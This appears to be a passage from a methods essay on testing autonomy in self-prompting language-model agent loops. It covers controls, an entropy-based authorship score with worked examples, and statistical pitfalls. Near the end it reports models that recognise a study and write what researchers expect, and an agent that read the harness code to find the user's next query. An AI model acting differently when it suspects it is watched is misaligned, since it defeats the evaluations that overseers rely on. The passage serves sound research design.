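In the partner test, which applies mainly to dialogues, the experimenter keeps one instance live and replaces the other's messages with fixed text. If the live instance still drifts into the cosmic themes of the Claude dialogues, it doesn't need a partner that drifts with it. If the fixed text is just "Continue." repeated thirty times, though, the model might start writing about the repetition. A second control could use recorded messages from an ordinary conversation, which would sound more natural but might pull the model back to that conversation's subject.

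The last test repeats the experiment with other models. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, the share of runs in which the model produced a file or set its own task ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B. Either model alone would have been a poor guide to language models in general. The models' ranking on this measure was similar in a nearly empty workspace (correlation 0.79), but their ranking by how often they read beyond the orientation files was not similar (correlation 0.19). A difference between models may therefore hold only in the setting where it was measured.

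All arms should run during the same period, in random order, because models change or become unavailable. Kozachek and Srivastava lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 and repeated one condition with Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs with a file that contradicted the records rose from 13% to 40%. If the two models had been in different arms, this difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the experimental change.

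### Measuring authorship in bits

Researchers in artificial life have tried to express autonomy as a number. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger et al., 2008) proposes measuring how much knowing a system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state, once the history of its environment is known. The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none.

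To apply the idea to a loop, let *M* be the model's last output, *I* the next instruction, and *P* whatever people or other outside sources have added. The score is

*A* = *H*(*I* | *P*) − *H*(*I* | *M*, *P*)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next instruction when we know only the outside input. The second is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the model's last output. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) uses the same measure on small simulated agents, with the agent's sensors in place of its whole environment. Here, we would likewise count only outside text that entered the model's context.

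Suppose that there are two possible topics, "memory" and "notes", and that each is equally likely overall, except where a timer fixes the topic.

| Loop | Uncertainty given outside input | Uncertainty given the model's output too | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timer always sends "notes" | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A person picks a topic, the model repeats it, and the person's choice becomes the next instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
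| The harness sends back the topic the model named | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The same, except that the harness switches topics one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| A relay script passes each reply to the other instance | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

For the fourth loop, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The outside input matters because, in the second loop, the model's output predicts the next instruction perfectly only because both repeat the person's choice.

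The relay gets the highest score possible with two topics, even though the script makes every call and fixes the number of turns. The score measures whether a model's words become the next instruction. It doesn't measure what starts each call, or whether the words return to the instance that wrote them. Bertschinger (2009), in a short summary of the same work, notes a close relationship between this kind of autonomy and memory. A script that copies text forward supplies a simple form of memory.

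We could measure continuation in the same way by replacing *I* with *R*, which records whether there is another call. The relay then scores zero, because there is always another call until the limit. But a self-paced loop in which the model happens to book every wake-up also scores zero. The model could have ended that run at any time, but *R* never varies in the data.

An experimenter can solve this problem by intervening on the system. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure, and Albantakis explains that using such versions means setting the system to different states instead of waiting for it to reach them. In the self-paced loop, an experimenter could replace the model's booking with a request to stop and see whether another call arrives. The note swap is the same kind of intervention, applied to the instruction.

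When the model and a person influence each other, the question of who wrote an instruction may have no single answer. Suppose the model proposes one of the two topics at random, and a person answers "yes" or "no, the other one", also at random. Neither the proposal nor the answer alone predicts the next instruction, but together they determine it. The formula assigns a full bit to the model, and if we swap the roles, it assigns a full bit to the person. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't divide responsibility in such cases.

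Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, takes a similar approach using prediction. G-autonomy measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future made from the past of outside variables. It suits numerical series, such as the share of each message that concerns memory. G-autonomy is based on Granger causality. According to Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy, a related information measure, when the variables follow a normal distribution.

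Real transcripts have far more than two topics. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a method that might handle them by turning text into embeddings and training an estimator of the information those embeddings share. The method measures agents' influence on their environment, so anyone adapting it would first need to check that a fixed timer scores close to zero.

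### How the tests go wrong

Szeider's three runs per model can suggest a difference but rarely establish one. All three of Claude Opus 4.1's runs were philosophical, but the Wilson interval for three out of three starts at 44%, so the model might write philosophy only about half the time. If three of three runs continued in one arm and one of three in the other, the difference would be 67 percentage points, larger than in the worked comparison, but the interval would still include zero, running from −6 to 94. Even fifteen runs can mislead. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one condition, Llama's rate of producing something rose from 53% to 100%.

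The information measure needs even more data. A ten-cycle run has nine transitions between cycles. If the agent changes topic every time, each output appears to predict the next instruction perfectly, so a simple calculation gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, even if the topics are random.

**Near-zero temperature.** At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so forty runs from the same prompt may be close to forty copies of one run. A confidence interval calculated as if they were independent will be much too narrow. Szeider used temperatures from 0.0 to 0.2, which may explain some of the consistency within models, though Grok 4 produced all three patterns at 0.0. Kozachek and Srivastava used 0.7.

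Low temperature also affects the score in bits. If the model's output is completely predictable from the outside input, the score is zero even when the model writes every instruction. An experimenter can avoid this problem by supplying variety, for example by swapping in notes on different topics. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) uses the same kind of quantity to study the variety that temperature is meant to control.

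**Operators who answer questions.** Szeider's operators gave brief replies, but some replies changed the course of a run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 asked the operator about the "win condition" of their exchange. The operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal", and the agent then wrote about how finitude creates meaning. Earlier, the same agent had moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged a comparison with Gödel's theorems.

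Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 only 0.7, so the operator had far more chances to influence Sonnet. Giving every message the same fixed reply would remove this difference. The drawback of removing the operator altogether is that agents can't ask questions. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, 32.4% of agents stated that they needed an instruction but had no action for requesting one.

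**Models that recognise a test.** A model that recognises a study may write what it expects researchers to want. One of the Opus agents described itself in its first cycle as "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter". The experimenter can count how often each arm mentions testing, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. An agent can also find clues in files. When Nachkov and colleagues asked their agent what the user's next query would be, it found the answer in the program that was running it. The experimenter should therefore keep the harness's code where the agent can't read it.

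If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in forty runs is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Publishing only the one striking transcript shows that the behaviour is possible, but readers can't judge how common it is without the other 39.

Sorting transcripts can also introduce selection. Szeider counts one Grok run as a project but notes its philosophical undertones, so another reader might have put it in a different group. Kozachek and Srivastava label each turn using published rules and have released all their logs. For a test of self-prompting, the experimenter should define what counts as continuing before the first run, have the transcripts labeled by someone who doesn't know which arm they came from, and publish every run, including those where nothing happened.
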